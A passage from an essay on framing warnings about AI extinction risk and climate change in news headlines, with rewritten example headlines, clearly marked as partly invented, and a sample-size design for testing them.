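Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that seals in the booster rockets could fail in the cold, but managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, while its engineers thought the chance was about one in 100. If AI could kill eight billion people, Price thinks we should demand much more safety than that, and suggests commercial aviation, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very rough upper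 limit on acceptable risk. Hubinger's 10% estimate is a million times higher. Even if that estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be a thousand times Price's limit.

Critics can object that nobody has reliable statistics on human extinction. Price replies that risk managers often have to rely on rough expert judgement, and that the Challenger engineers had no large trials either. A harder objection is that if tiny chances of enormous harm count for so much, anyone could block any project by inventing a terrible enough disaster. Price accepts that this worry is reasonable in general, but points out that the probabilities leading AI scientists give are not tiny.

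The argument persuasively supports covering the risk seriously, but it doesn't justify exaggerating it. A 10% chance of extinction deserves a prominent headline because 10% is far too high, and a writer who presents extinction as certain omits the probability that justifies the headline.

Exaggeration can also make people less likely to trust later warnings, an effect that is easy to overlook. An emergency room can treat many false alarms as heart attacks without making the next patient less believable, but public warnings all depend on the same trust. Even an honest forecaster who issues ten unrelated warnings, each with a 10% chance of coming true, should expect nine of them to pass without a disaster. Readers can fairly count those nine as failures if the headlines said "will", but not if they said "could" and gave the odds. Research on tornado warnings suggests that the loss of trust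 would be modest, but people need to believe a warning about extinction before any disaster can confirm it.

### Two headlines rewritten

A rewritten headline is meant to keep the severity and the uncertainty and add a response that might help. Time's headline on the climate indicators is real. The other headlines below are invented, as are the public consultation and the bill, so an editor could use those lines only where they were true.

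| Version | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming | Climate Change Is Accelerating Faster Than We Can Respond, Scientists Warn | Humanity faces doom from AI, researcher warns |
| Too soft | Scientists publish annual update on climate indicators | Researcher calls for more attention to AI safety |
| Rewritten | Warming is speeding up, scientists warn. How bad it gets depends on emissions | Anthropic researcher sees over 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade |
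| Line below the headline | Seven of 16 indicators are at record extremes. Residents can comment on the state's clean-electricity plan until Friday | Experts disagree about the odds. A bill in Congress would require independent safety tests, which some say would not be enough |

The climate rewrite keeps the claim that warming is accelerating, which the temperature record supports, and drops the judgement that people can't respond fast enough. An editor who thinks that judgement is important can report it in the article, along with who made it and why. "How bad it gets depends on emissions" conveys the uncertainty and the remedy without implying that disaster begins at a fixed threshold.

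The line about the consultation applies Hart and Feldman's result by giving readers a way to take part. It includes a date and a place to comment but leaves what to say up to them, so it is less likely to annoy someone like Dan, who ignored the order to save water. A line about recycling would be easier to act on but less credible.

AI is harder, because experts disagree about the remedy as well as the risk. Independent tests might catch some dangerous systems, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks only a halt to development would be enough. The line below the headline therefore describes the bill without a promise that it would work. This may do less than a confident promise to convince readers that something can be done. But if no credible remedy exists, it is more honest to say so than to invent one.

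The rewritten AI headline is still frightening, arguably more so than the vague "doom", because it gives a number and a time period. Some readers may feel relieved because they had assumed a much higher number. Either reaction is fine if readers' beliefs end up closer to the researcher's estimate.

Some of the other options don't suit these stories. Framing environmental news as an opportunity helped people remember it, but there is little opportunity in a warning of extinction. Stating how much time was left drew more clicks on drought warnings, but the climate story has no deadline. Opening with present harms from AI may persuade more people, but it would change the subject of this story.

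### How to test the rewrites

To test either rewrite, an outlet could randomly show each reader one of four versions: a neutral headline, the alarming one, the rewritten one with its extra line, or the rewritten one without it. The outlet would need the neutral headline to detect a backfire. Comparing the last two versions would show whether the extra line makes a difference.

The number of readers required depends on the size of the effect. For an outcome measured on a scale, such as worry or support for a policy, the usual formula for the number of people in each group is

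n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

| Effect to detect | Example | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Roughly the average fear appeal | 174 |
| 0.18 | Hopeful messages about what the reader can do | 484 |
| 0.08 | The average attempt to raise hope | 2,450 |

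A test of four headlines would need about 9,800 people to detect an effect as small as 0.08. With about 200 people in each group, Hart and Feldman could reliably detect only effects of about 0.28 or more, so in several of their null results they could have missed effects as large as those of the average hopeful message.

Even 9,800 people may not be enough to show whether a headline loses readers who doubt the problem. If doubters make up 15% of the audience, each group needs about 16,300 people to include 2,450 of them. Measuring rare actions takes even larger samples. If 2% of readers normally write to a legislator, detecting a rise to 2.2% takes roughly 81,000 people per group. A large news site or campaign mailing list could reach that many people, but few university laboratories could.

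Clicks are easy to count, but they are a poor measure of whether a headline achieved its purpose. They can also mislead researchers who then compare only the people who clicked. In this invented example, 10,000 people see each headline.

| | Alarming | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 300 | 200 |
| Donated | 30 | 24 |
| Donated, as a share of those who clicked | 10% | 12% |
| Donated, as a share of everyone who saw it | 0.30% | 0.24% |

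Among everyone who saw a headline, the alarming one raised more donations, although a difference of six donors could easily be due to chance. The rewritten headline looks better among people who clicked, but the two headlines attracted different people, so that comparison is no longer randomized.

A good test would also ask a random sample from each group, including people who didn't click, how severe and how likely they think the danger is. If the AI headline leaves people thinking the researcher said 90%, it has misled them, even if many of them shared it. The same survey could measure trust in the outlet and support for specific policies. To measure action, the outlet could let people give away part of a real prize, as Chiancone and colleagues did, or count the comments that reach the public consultation.

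None of the headline experiments has measured whether readers avoid later stories. The outlet could test this by offering everyone in the test the same new story under the same headline a month later and counting how many people from each original group open it.
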